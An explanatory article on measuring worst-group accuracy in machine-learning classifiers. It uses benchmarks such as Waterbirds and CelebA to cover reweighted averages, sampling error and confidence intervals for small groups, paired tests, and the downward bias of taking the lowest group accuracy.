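# Measuring worst-group accuracy on group-balanced test sets and reweighting average accuracy to the training distribution

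## What are average accuracy and worst-group accuracy, and why do they need different test sets?

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into categories. It might name the kind of bird in a photograph, or label an online comment toxic or harmless. Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the fraction of examples it labels correctly, on a test set not used in training. Overall accuracy can be very high even when the classifier fails on almost every example of some rare kind. Researchers who worry about such failures also report the accuracy on whichever kind of example the classifier handles worst.

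An ordinary test set contains few examples from a rare group, so it measures the classifier's accuracy on them only roughly. Some benchmarks therefore include far more rare examples than random sampling would. Their users then weight the results so that the average accuracy still describes data with the original proportions.

### Groups, attributes and the Waterbirds benchmark

The usual test case is Waterbirds, an image benchmark that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Each image combines a bird from one photograph with a land or water background from another. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land.

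The background is a *spurious attribute*, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. A gull in a bamboo forest is still a waterbird, but a classifier that treats forest as a sign of landbirds will get it wrong, even though it can do very well on the training data.

A label and an attribute together define a *group*. Waterbirds has two labels and two backgrounds, hence four groups. The fraction of a dataset that belongs to a group is its *group share*, written π_g for group g in the training set. Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (2024), in *ExMap*, list the number of images in each group, and the shares follow by division:

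| Group | Training images | Training share (π_g) | Test images | Test share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 | 38.9% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 | 38.9% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 | 11.1% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 | 11.1% |
| All | 4,795 | 100% | 5,794 | 100% |

The training set has only 56 waterbirds on land. The test set over-represents rare groups by design, as described above, so half of its waterbirds are on land and half of its landbirds are on water.

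Small groups are often classified badly, but some are easy. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) calls the smallest group in each class a minority group and reserves "worst group" for the one with the lowest test accuracy. *Correcting Performance Estimation Bias in Imbalanced Classification with Minority Subconcepts* (Maxson, Corizzo and colleagues, 2026) also warns against treating every rare subpopulation as a hard one. Identifying the worst group therefore requires measuring each group's accuracy.

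### The two accuracies

Let a_g stand for the accuracy on group g: of all the examples in that group, the fraction that the classifier labels correctly. On data with the training set's group shares, the average accuracy is

average accuracy = Σ_g π_g a_g

where the sum runs over all the groups. Each group counts in proportion to its size. Worst-group accuracy ignores size and takes the lowest of the group accuracies:

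worst-group accuracy = min_g a_g

Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy can differ widely. A classifier that uses only the background would answer "landbird" for every land scene and "waterbird" for every water scene. It would be right about every landbird on land and every waterbird on water, which make up 73.0% and 22.0% of the training set, and wrong about all the rest. Weighted by those training shares, its average accuracy would be 95%, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

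Waterbirds on land have a weight of 1.2% in the formula for average accuracy, so a classifier that went from getting all of them right to getting all of them wrong would lose 1.2 percentage points. Someone comparing two averages could easily attribute a drop that small to chance.

The same arithmetic applies within a single class. Maxson and colleagues describe a class in which 90% of the examples are easy. The classifier gets 95% of the easy examples right but only 10% of the others. Its accuracy on the whole class is 86.5%, which gives little reason to suspect that it does so badly on a tenth of the examples.

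### How worst-group accuracy became a standard measure

Sagawa and colleagues drew attention to worst-group accuracy with experiments that compared two ways of training a neural network. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the standard method, minimizes the average loss (a numerical penalty for bad predictions) over the training set. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) instead minimizes the loss of the worst group.

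The comparison used Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, labeled by whether the person has blond hair. The spurious attribute is gender, and blond men account for 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, labeled by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious attribute is the presence of a negation word such as "never" in the second sentence, because negation often accompanies contradiction in this dataset. The smallest MultiNLI group, pairs whose second sentence follows from the first and contains a negation word, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

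With ordinary settings, the ERM models had these test accuracies:

| Dataset | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 37.3 |
| CelebA | 94.8% | 41.1% | 53.7 |
| MultiNLI | 82.5% | 65.7% | 16.8 |

On CelebA, a model with an average accuracy near 95% misclassified more than half of the examples in its worst group, even though the task has only two classes.

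This was not visible in the training results, where the same models classified at least 99.9% of even their worst group correctly. They had fitted the rare examples without learning anything that carried over to new ones. Accuracy on the 56 training images of waterbirds on land therefore doesn't show how well a model classifies waterbirds on land in general. Measuring that requires enough new images of them.

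Another pair of results from the same experiments shows even more clearly why worst-group accuracy is needed. Sagawa and colleagues also trained Waterbirds models for one pass through the data, a way of stopping a network before it memorizes its training set. The ERM model then had an average accuracy of 93.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%, compared with 93.2% and 86.0% for the group DRO model. Someone choosing by average accuracy would have gained 0.6 points by picking the ERM model, which is close to the imaginary classifier that depends only on the background.

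These figures are no longer the state of the art. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, got 85.5% on the worst Waterbirds group from plain ERM, after a careful search over training settings. In a comparison in *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026), the best methods reached about 93%.

The gap on CelebA has changed little since 2019. Luo and colleagues' own ERM baseline averaged 95.5% but scored 44.6% on the worst group. The problem also affects models that were not trained on the skewed training set. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports that a CLIP model, a type of network that matches images to written descriptions, averaged 75.3% on Waterbirds and scored 47.2% on its worst group without any training on that dataset. Worst-group accuracy is now the standard metric for reliance on spurious attributes, and *When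 Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) traces that status to Waterbirds and CelebA.

The measure also affects which models researchers choose. Idrissi and colleagues chose their training settings and when to stop training by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, a separate set of examples used for such choices. When they chose by average accuracy instead, ERM's worst-group accuracy on the test data fell by an average of 15.6 points across four benchmarks. Measuring the rare group poorly can therefore lead researchers to select a worse model.

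### Why the worst group is also the worst mix

Worst-group accuracy has a second meaning, which explains much of its appeal. In a *group shift*, the group shares change between training and use, but the kind of examples within each group stays the same. For example, a camera trap in a coastal forest might photograph a much larger share of waterbirds on land than the training set contains. If the new shares are q_g, which are nonnegative and sum to one, the classifier's accuracy in the new setting is Σ_g q_g a_g.

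Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy a model can have under any mix of groups. A weighted average is never lower than the smallest of its values, so the accuracy under any mix is at least min_g a_g, and it equals min_g a_g when the worst group makes up all of the data. Sagawa and colleagues use the same fact, stated for losses, to turn a search over infinitely many mixes into a comparison of a few groups. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, describe worst-group accuracy as performance under an "extreme mixture" of this kind.

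The classifier that depends only on the background scores 95% with the training shares, 50% when half the birds have the wrong background, and 0% when all of them do. For the 2019 ERM model on Waterbirds, the average accuracy of 97.3% was an estimate for one particular mix of groups, and the worst-group accuracy of 60.0% was an estimate of the lowest accuracy the model could have on any mix.

That floor is pessimistic, since hardly anyone will deploy a bird classifier where every bird is a waterbird on land. But it doesn't require a forecast of the group shares, and Jo and colleagues note that research on spurious correlations normally assumes no reliable forecast exists. Someone who had one would probably learn more from an average weighted by the shares they expected.

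The floor also holds only when the proportions of the groups change, not when the pictures within a group do. Jo and colleagues built a version of CelebA in which none of the blond men in the training set wore glasses and all of those in the test set did. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 89.3% on the ordinary CelebA and 59.8% on this version.

### The conflict over the test set

If a test set has the same group shares as the training set, we can calculate average accuracy by dividing the number of correct answers by the number of examples. This is the *raw test average*. Accuracy on the rare group is harder to measure reliably. Of 5,794 test images with the training shares, only about 68 would be waterbirds on land, and the measured accuracy on them would depend heavily on which 68 were in the sample. This variation between finite samples is called *sampling error*.

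Group accuracy is even less precise on smaller datasets. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) uses a variant of Waterbirds whose validation set is skewed like the training data. Only 13 of that set's 1,199 images show waterbirds on land, so a single image moves that group's accuracy by 7.7 points. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), some validation sets had two examples per minority group, so accuracy on such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. According to the study, some methods probably gave erratic results because these tiny groups made the choice between models unreliable.

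A *group-balanced test set* fixes this by deliberately over-representing rare groups. The actual Waterbirds test set has 642 waterbirds on land, more than nine times as many as it would have at the training proportions. Adding examples of a group makes the measurement of a_g more precise without changing the quantity being measured. Changing the group proportions also doesn't change what worst-group accuracy means, because its formula doesn't include them.

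Average accuracy, however, does depend on the group proportions. In the balanced Waterbirds test set, half of all birds appear against the wrong background, so a classifier that depends only on the background would score 50%, against 95% on data like the training set. A reader who took the 50% for accuracy under training conditions would be off by 45 points. The two averages generally differ unless the classifier is equally accurate on every group, in which case its worst-group accuracy equals its average. Sagawa and colleagues therefore weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set, and their 97.3% for Waterbirds is a *reweighted average* of this kind.

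## How many test examples does the smallest group need?

When a classifier's accuracy on a group is near 90%, about 140 test examples from that group are enough to measure it to within 5 points with 95% confidence, and about 3,500 are enough to measure it to within 1 point. At a given confidence level, the margin of error depends only on the accuracy and the number of test examples in the group.

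### The standard error of one group's accuracy

Give each test image from a group a score of 1 if the classifier gets it right and 0 if it doesn't. The group's true accuracy, a, is the mean score over an unlimited supply of such images. Because 0 and 1 are their own squares, the mean of the squared scores is also a, so the variance of a single score is a − a², or a(1 − a). Averaging n independent scores divides that variance by n. The square root of the result is the *standard error*, roughly the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one:

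standard error = √(a(1 − a) / n)

Nobody knows a exactly, so researchers substitute the measured accuracy, â. When n is large, the measured accuracy varies from sample to sample in a roughly normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard errors of its center. This gives the usual 95% interval:

â ± 1.96 √(â(1 − â) / n)

If many researchers each collected their own test images and calculated this interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy.

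The formula doesn't include the size of the whole test set, so the accuracy for a group with 50 images is equally uncertain whether the test set has 500 images or 50,000. Because n is under a square root, halving that uncertainty takes four times as many examples from that group.

The product a(1 − a) is largest when the accuracy is 50%. Groups that a classifier handles badly, including the worst group, therefore tend to need more test examples than groups it handles well. Measuring an accuracy of 60% takes 2.7 times as many examples as measuring an accuracy of 90% to the same precision.

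### The smallest groups in Waterbirds and CelebA

The Waterbirds test set has 1,284 waterbirds, of which 642 are on land. If 5% were on land, as in the training set, there would be about 64 (or 68 if the proportion of waterbirds also matched the training set). The 2019 ERM model has a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. With the actual 642 images, the standard error is 1.9 points and the interval is 56% to 64%. With 64 images, the standard error would be 6.1 points and the interval would be 48% to 72%, so we couldn't rule out that the model does worse than chance on waterbirds on land.

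CelebA has no such reserve of rare examples. Its test split contains 180 blond men, so each photograph changes that group's accuracy by 0.56 points. The worst-group accuracies that Sagawa and colleagues report for CelebA are consistent with this count, since all of them are multiples of 1/180, up to rounding. For example, 41.1% is 74 correct answers and 88.9% is 160.

Sagawa and colleagues also published a "binomial standard deviation" beside each accuracy in one comparison. This is the standard error defined above, and anyone can reproduce it from the group sizes. The comparison includes upweighting, a training method that draws examples from every group equally often.

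| Dataset and method | Worst-group accuracy | Test examples in group | Standard error from the formula | Published error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ERM | 63.7% | 642 | 1.90 | 1.9 |
| Waterbirds, upweighting | 88.0% | 642 | 1.28 | 1.3 |
| Waterbirds, group DRO | 91.4% | 642 | 1.11 | 1.1 |
| CelebA, ERM | 47.8% | 180 | 3.72 | 3.7 |
| CelebA, upweighting | 83.3% | 180 | 2.78 | 2.8 |
| CelebA, group DRO | 88.9% | 180 | 2.34 | 2.3 |

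The 2.3 in "88.9 ± 2.3" is a single standard error, though a reader might take the range for a 95% interval. The 95% interval is nearly twice as wide, from 84.3% to 93.5%.

To plan a test set, we can turn the formula around. For an interval of plus or minus h, the number of examples needed is

n = 1.96² a(1 − a) / h²

The last column below shows how large a random test set would need to be to contain enough examples for the 90% case if the group made up 1.2% of it, as waterbirds on land do in the training data.

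| Interval | Examples needed at 90% accuracy | Examples needed at 60% accuracy | Ordinary test set (90% accuracy, 1.2% share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ± 1 point | 3,458 | 9,220 | about 296,000 |
| ± 2 points | 865 | 2,305 | about 74,000 |
| ± 5 points | 139 | 369 | about 11,900 |

At 90% accuracy, the interval is ±2.3 points for the 642 images in Waterbirds' smallest test group and ±4.4 points for the 180 in CelebA's. Neither benchmark can measure a single model's worst-group accuracy to within a point. These intervals also assume that the worst group is fixed in advance, and picking the lowest of several noisy accuracies adds more error.

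### When the normal approximation fails

The interval above is unreliable when n is small or when the accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. For example, the skewed Waterbirds validation set has only 13 waterbirds on land. If a model gets 12 of them right, its measured accuracy is 92.3% and the interval runs from 77.8% to 106.8%. If it gets all 13 right, the standard error is zero and the interval contains only 100%, even though a model with a true accuracy of 90% would get all 13 right about a quarter of the time.

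The *Wilson interval* avoids both problems. For each possible true accuracy, it uses the standard error that would apply if that accuracy were correct, and it keeps the accuracies that lie within 1.96 of those standard errors of the measured value. With z = 1.96, the endpoints are

[â + z²/2n ± z √(â(1 − â)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 12 right answers out of 13, this gives 66.7% to 98.6%. For 13 out of 13, it gives 77.2% to 100%.

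The *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses exact binomial probabilities. It excludes an accuracy only if a count at least as high as the observed one, or a count at least as low, would occur less than 2.5% of the time at that accuracy. The interval contains the true accuracy in at least 95% of samples, but it is usually wider than necessary. For 12 correct answers out of 13, it runs from 64.0% to 99.8%.

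In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested these intervals on simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions with known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the normal interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time instead of the intended 95%. The bootstrap interval, which estimates error by resampling the test data, also contained it too rarely. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one over Clopper–Pearson. The free Python library SciPy calculates both the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), a toolbox for checking medical imaging models group by group, also uses Wilson intervals for accuracy.

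For CelebA's blond men, the Wilson and normal intervals differ by less than a point at each end. Group DRO classifies 160 of 180 correctly, which gives a Wilson interval of 83.5% to 92.7%. For a group with a few dozen examples, the two intervals can differ by several points. The Wilson interval needs no extra data, so there is little reason to use the normal formula on a rare group.

These calculations assume the test examples are independent. CelebA contains many photographs of the same people, so its 180 test images of blond men probably show fewer than 180 men. If a classifier fails on one photograph of a man, it may well fail on the others. The real sampling error is then larger than the formula gives. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals that ignore such clusters of related examples are too narrow, and that the standard correction for clusters is also unreliable when there is little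 data.

### Telling two methods apart

Researchers often care less about one model's accuracy than about whether a new method beats an old one. If each method had its own test images, the errors would combine:

standard error of the difference = √(a₁(1 − a₁)/n₁ + a₂(1 − a₂)/n₂)

In the CelebA comparison, group DRO beat upweighting by 5.6 points on the worst group, or 10 photographs out of 180. The formula gives a standard error of 3.6 points for that difference, so the 95% interval runs from −1.6 to 12.7 points. Upweighting could therefore still be the better method.

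But both methods classified the same 180 photographs. Some blond men are easy for any model and some are hard for any model, and those photographs say nothing about which method is better. Only the photographs on which the methods disagree matter. *McNemar's test* uses just these. If b is the number that only the first method gets right and c the number that only the second gets right, the test statistic is

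χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level.

Suppose group DRO and upweighting disagreed on 20 photographs, with group DRO right on 15 and upweighting right on 5. The statistic would be 5.0, and the 95% interval for the difference would run from 0.8 to 10.4 points. If they had disagreed on 40, split 25 to 15, the difference would still be 10 photographs, but the statistic would be only 2.5 and the result inconclusive. The two published accuracies, 88.9% and 83.3%, are the same in both cases. Readers need the individual predictions to tell the cases apart, which is a good reason to release them.

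Pairing, or testing both methods on the same images, can reduce the number of examples needed by more than half. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement from 90% to 92%, a researcher needs about 3,200 images from the group for each method if the methods are tested on separate images. If both methods see the same images and disagree on 6% of them, about 1,200 are enough. At the same rate of disagreement, a researcher can reliably detect a difference of about 2.7 points with Waterbirds' 642 images and about 5 points with CelebA's 180. A one-point difference between methods is therefore too small to detect reliably on either benchmark.

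The chance of detecting a real difference is called *power*. Soon after worst-group accuracy became popular, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) raised concerns about power in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. For test sets from GLUE, a collection of language tasks, they estimated the smallest improvement over the best model of the time that each set could detect with 80% power. For the smallest set, with 147 examples, this was 5.26 points, but the improvements researchers had claimed on it averaged 1.72 points. They predicted adequate power for only 46% of the published comparisons they examined.

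Low power can hide real improvements, and it often exaggerates the differences that reach significance, because only a large measured difference can be significant on a small test set. Card and colleagues wrote about whole test sets, but a rare group inside a large test set has the same problem. CelebA's test set has 180 blond men, only slightly more than the 147 examples in the smallest GLUE task.

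In *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, Ethayarajh (2020) calculated how many examples it takes to show with 95% confidence that a gap between groups is real. For a system that is 5 points more accurate on sentences that fit gender stereotypes than on sentences that don't, it takes 11,903 examples. That is 3.8 times as many as there were in WinoBias, the largest dataset for measuring this kind of bias.

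That number is probably too pessimistic. It rests on Bernstein's inequality, which holds for any distribution of errors, and on the largest variance the errors could have. With the binomial formula and two equal groups, the confidence interval for a measured gap of 5 points excludes zero with about 1,540 examples, or 770 per group, in the least favorable case, when both accuracies are near 50%. WinoBias has 3,160 examples. The concern still applies to rare groups, such as blond men in CelebA, whose test split has only 180 of them.

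### Why repeated training runs don't measure sampling error

In many papers, the ± after each accuracy shows how much it varies when researchers train the same model with several *seeds*. A seed is a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the order in which the neural network sees the examples. Every run uses the same test images, so the ± doesn't account for the number of test images or for chance in which ones ended up in the test set.

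Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, state their method clearly enough to make the comparison. Their ± is a 95% interval calculated from the spread across runs, with five runs on CelebA and ten on their other datasets. For group DRO on CelebA, they report a worst-group accuracy of 89.3 ± 0.9. The 95% sampling interval for that accuracy on 180 images is about ±4.5, five times as wide. (It could be somewhat narrower for an average of five models, if the models make mistakes on different photographs.)

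A hundred runs would reduce the ±0.9 to about ±0.2 but wouldn't close the gap, because the test set would still contain the same 180 blond men.

*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) reports a more extreme case. Its main experiments on Waterbirds and CelebA trained only the last layer of each network, and for ERM and one other method the optimizer reached the same solution whatever the seed. The standard deviation across seeds was therefore exactly zero, even though the 51.0% that ERM scored on the worst Waterbirds group in one setting was surely not an exact measure of its accuracy. The paper points this out and computes its intervals by resampling the data splits as well as the seeds.

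*Vision-Language Model-Based Phase-OTDR Event Classification* (2026), a study of signals from fiber-optic sensors, reports both errors for a model with about 97% accuracy. The researchers adapted the model to 20 random draws of training examples and tested it on the same 720 images each time. They separately calculated the binomial standard error from the finite test set, which was 0.65 points. The combined standard error from both sources was 0.78 points. Independent errors combine by adding their squares, so the test set accounts for about 70% of the total variance. The researchers also warn that images from the same recording session may be correlated, which would make the true error larger.

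The standard error of an average over R runs is roughly √(sampling error² + s²/R), where s is the standard deviation between runs. For the CelebA result from Sohoni and colleagues, including the variation between seeds raises the standard error only slightly, from 2.30 points to 2.35.

Which error a paper should report depends on its claim. A claim about how well one finished model classifies blond men needs the sampling error and can ignore variation between seeds. A claim that one training method is better than another needs both, preferably from paired predictions, because a method might score higher on one seed by luck. Intervals from seeds alone are enough only to show which method scores higher on these particular test images.

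### When there are no more examples

Benchmark designers can sometimes create or collect more examples from rare groups, but hospitals often can't, at least not quickly. In *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data*, Feeney, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested two published models that detect aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, from ultrasound scans. Each of the dataset's three predefined test sets had about 120 scans, of which only four or five were from Black patients.

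On those patients, one model's balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracies on the different classes) was 33.3%, 83.3% and 66.7% on the three test sets. The 95% interval ran from 0% to 100%. For white patients, with at least 100 scans in each test set, it ran from 62.7% to 83.8%. Feeney and colleagues concluded that they couldn't tell from the data whether the models work for the smaller groups. That conclusion is more useful than an average that looks reassuring because most of the patients are white.

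One response is to exclude very small groups, and the toolbox from Sutariya and Petersen lets users set a minimum group size. This prevents people from reading too much into five scans, but the accuracy on the excluded group remains unknown, and the lowest accuracy among the remaining groups is not a substitute for it.

Another response is to use data from larger groups to help estimate accuracy on small ones. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) describes a way to do this for groups defined by combinations of attributes, such as age and sex. The method fits a regression to all of the test data to estimate how accuracy depends on the attributes, then predicts the accuracy for each combination. In experiments on two public datasets and on partly synthetic data, these estimates were considerably more accurate than those from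 the standard approach of measuring each group separately, especially for small groups.

The gain depends on the groups having something in common, which is hard to assume when there are spurious correlations. Suppose a bird classifier gets 99% of landbirds on land right, 80% of landbirds on water and 95% of waterbirds on water. A land background probably hurts accuracy on waterbirds, and waterbirds on land may well be the worst group. But a simple regression that assumes a land background helps waterbirds as much as it helps landbirds (working in log-odds, so that no prediction exceeds 100%) would predict 99.8% accuracy for them.

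We could add a term that lets the effect of the background differ between the two kinds of bird. But with only four groups, the estimate for waterbirds on land would then depend entirely on that group's own images, so pooling would no longer help. The 2024 study uses goodness-of-fit tests to check whether a simpler model is adequate. These tests can detect an inadequate model if the group has enough examples, but they have little power if it has only a handful.

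Mixed models make a weaker assumption, that the groups' accuracies are draws from a common distribution. The estimate for a group with little data therefore moves toward the overall mean, while the estimate for a group with a lot of data stays close to its measured accuracy. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, recommends explicit statistical models of this family for AI benchmarks.

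Pulling estimates toward the mean can make worst-group accuracy look too high. A model might get 6 of 13 waterbirds on land right, or 46%, when the other groups lead us to expect about 95%. If we give that expectation the weight of 20 additional examples, the pooled estimate is (6 + 19) / (13 + 20), or 76%. This is an improvement if the 46% was bad luck, but if the classifier really does depend on the background, pooling hides much of the failure that the test was supposed to find.

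Unlabeled examples can help too. *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (2020) combines a small labeled sample with a larger unlabeled one. Classifiers usually give a confidence score with each answer, and if answers scored at 80% are right 80% of the time, the scores can be used to estimate accuracy without labels. Raw scores are rarely that accurate, so the method uses the labeled examples to correct them. In the paper's experiments, adding unlabeled data significantly reduced the error of the estimates. But a classifier that relies on the background may be very confident about a gull in a forest and still be wrong, so correcting its scores for waterbirds on land requires labeled images of waterbirds on land.

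## Why is the lowest of several group accuracies itself a biased figure?

Suppose a classifier's true accuracy is 80% in each of four groups, so its true worst-group accuracy is also 80%. If we test it on 200 images from each group, the lowest of the four measured accuracies will be about 77.1% on average. With ten such groups, it will be about 75.6%.

Each group's measured accuracy is an unbiased estimate, meaning its errors average to zero over many samples. The lowest of these accuracies is biased downward, because taking the minimum tends to select a group that happened to get harder test images.

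### How far the minimum falls

The proof is short. Let w be the group with the lowest true accuracy. In any sample, the minimum can't be higher than the measured accuracy of w, since w is one of the groups. Averaging over all possible samples gives

E[min_g â_g] ≤ E[â_w] = a_w = min_g a_g

where E stands for the average over samples. The two sides are equal only if w has the lowest measured accuracy every time. *Ensemble Bootstrapping for Q-Learning* (2021) gives the same argument for the largest of several averages, which tends to be too high.

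The bias is easiest to calculate when k groups have the same true accuracy and the same number of test images. The expected minimum is then roughly c_k standard errors below the true accuracy, where c_k grows slowly with the number of groups. It is 0.564 for two groups, 1.029 for four and 1.539 for ten. At 80% accuracy with 200 images per group, one standard error is 2.83 points, so the minimum of four groups is on average about 2.9 points too low. The table shows the bias when every group has 200 images and when a total of 800 images is split equally among the groups.

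| Groups, all with a true accuracy of 80% | Expected minimum with 200 images per group | Expected minimum with 800 images in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.4% | 78.9% |
| 4 | 77.1% | 77.1% |
| 10 | 75.6% | 72.9% |

Splitting a fixed test set into more groups biases the lowest group accuracy further downward, because more groups could score low by chance and each group's accuracy is noisier when it has fewer examples.

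The bias shrinks quickly when one group really is worse than the others. If the true accuracies are 70%, 80%, 80% and 80%, the first group almost always comes out lowest, and the expected minimum is less than a tenth of a point below 70%. This makes comparisons between training methods unfair, because the bias lowers a method's score more when the method is better at equalizing the groups. A method that raises the bad group from 70% to 80% has improved worst-group accuracy by 10 points, but the measured improvement will average about 7.1 points, because the four groups are now tied and the minimum is biased again.

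Adding a fixed amount to the minimum does not correct the bias in general. Adding 2.9 points would remove the bias for the four tied groups, but it would make the figure too high for the classifier with one bad group, whose minimum was already nearly correct. The right correction depends on the gaps between the true accuracies, which are unknown. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) states that no general unbiased estimator exists for the largest of several means, even when the estimate of each mean is unbiased. Reversing the signs gives the same result for the smallest.

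### Why small groups cause most of the error

*Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) gives an upper limit on the bias of a maximum, which applies equally to a minimum:

bias ≤ √( (k − 1)/k × sum of the k sampling variances )

For four groups of 200 images at 80% accuracy, the limit is 4.9 points and the actual bias is 2.9 points. The limit is loose, but it shows where the error comes from. A group's sampling variance is inversely proportional to its number of test images, so one very small group can account for most of the summed variance.

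Suppose the 800 images and the true accuracy of 80% stay the same, but one group has 20 images and the other three have 260 each. The small group now accounts for 81% of the total variance. It comes out lowest in about 38% of samples, although it is no harder than the others. When it does, its measured accuracy averages about 71%, compared with about 78% when one of the large groups comes out lowest. The expected minimum over all samples is about 75.2%, so the bias has grown from 2.9 points to 4.8 with the same classifier and test set size.

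Balancing the test set reduces this bias but does not remove it. Suppose a classifier had a true accuracy of 90% on all four Waterbirds groups. On 5,794 test images split among the groups in the same proportions as the training set, its measured worst-group accuracy would be about 2 points too low on average. On the actual test set, which has the same number of images but at least 642 in every group, it would be about 1 point too low. This remaining bias is as large as many of the differences between published methods.

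Octadion and colleagues encountered this bias in a setting where the groups' true values should be nearly equal. They studied conformal prediction, in which a classifier returns a set of labels and uses a separate calibration sample to decide how large the set must be to contain the right label 90% of the time. When they calibrated each of the four groups separately, every group's coverage (the share of its examples whose set contained the right label) was close to 90%, but the lowest coverage was 1.8 to 4.5 points below the mean of the four.

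To check whether something had gone wrong, the researchers simulated an exactly valid procedure with their own group sizes. Its lowest group coverage averaged 87.0% on Waterbirds and 88.5% on CelebA, compared with 86.6% and 88.0% in the real experiments. Almost all of the shortfall came from reporting a minimum. Before the experiments, they had required worst-group coverage to be within 2 points of the target for every training method, and their results met this criterion in only one of eight settings. On Waterbirds, even the exactly valid procedure would typically have failed it.

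In a further simulation, the valid procedure's minimum was lower on average when the minority groups were smaller. It averaged 84.2% with 13 calibration examples in each of the two minority groups and 88.0% with 250 in each.

### What goes wrong even with equal groups

In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, Marchenko and Somov (2026) tested worst-group scores for prompt optimization on data with equally sized groups. In prompt optimization, a program repeatedly rewrites a language model's instructions and keeps the version that scores best. Researchers who want a model to work for every group often report how much the best prompt raises worst-group accuracy over the original, or seed, prompt. Calculating that gain involves selecting both the best of many prompts and the worst of several groups from noisy data.

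The study used three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Question for the model | Groups | Test examples per group and label | Prompts compared with the seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | Is this online comment toxic? | 8 identities that comments mention | 200 | 36 |
| MultiNLI | Does the second sentence contradict the first? | 10 genres of text | 250 | 33 |
| Multilingual toxicity | Is this comment toxic? | 6 languages | 250 | 20 |

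Most of the prompts came from optimizers. The rest were eleven one-line edits of the seed prompt that changed only how strict it was. The main model was Gemma 3 12B. The groups depend on the attribute alone, and each group's score is its balanced accuracy over the two labels.

To measure uncertainty, Marchenko and Somov used a paired bootstrap. They drew 4,000 resamples of the test examples within each combination of group and label, and scored every prompt on the same resamples. To estimate how much the best prompt would appear to gain if no prompt were really better than the seed, they subtracted each prompt's observed gain from its resampled gains, making its average gain about zero. They then recorded the largest gain in each resample.

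| Benchmark | Best gain in worst-group balanced accuracy | Average best gain by chance | Gain that chance exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 1.9 points | 2.7 points | 5.0 points |
| MultiNLI | 3.8 points | 1.4 points | 3.0 points |
| Multilingual toxicity | 3.4 points | 1.9 points | 4.4 points |

On CivilComments, the best of 36 prompts gained less than the best of 36 useless prompts would gain on average. A researcher who reported only that prompt would have reported an improvement of 1.9 points. The lower of the two label accuracies on the whole test set did change significantly for 31 of the 36 prompts, rising for 14 and falling for 17. But the prompts mostly traded mistakes on toxic comments for mistakes on harmless ones, and none significantly improved balanced accuracy on the whole test set.

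Only the MultiNLI gain was larger than chance could easily explain. On all three benchmarks, the average gain from chance was about three times as large for the lowest group accuracy as for balanced accuracy on the whole test set, partly because each group contains only a fraction of the examples.

The bias also depends on how clearly one group is the worst. On CivilComments, the median prompt kept the same worst group in only 47% of the bootstrap resamples, and four of the eight identities were the worst group for at least one prompt. The worst group stayed the same in 91% of resamples on MultiNLI and 93% on multilingual toxicity. The minimum was biased downward by 1.3 points on CivilComments, but by only about 0.1 points on the other two. Equal group sizes can't prevent this bias, because it comes from groups having similar true accuracies.

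The minimum can also hide a real gain. On multilingual toxicity, the worst language under the seed prompt was Amharic, with a balanced accuracy of 72.1%. One optimized prompt raised it to 78.2%, a significant gain of 6.1 points. But German became the new minimum after falling from 77.7% to 74.5%, a drop that was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Worst-group balanced accuracy therefore rose by only 2.4 points, which was not significant.

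The new prompt caught 85% of toxic Amharic comments, compared with 76% for the best one-line edit, at almost the same rate of false alarms, so the gain in Amharic was more than a change in strictness. A second prompt from the same optimizer gained 5.5 points on Amharic and 3.4 on the minimum. Someone choosing by the minimum would pick the second prompt, even though the first did better on the language that needed help most.

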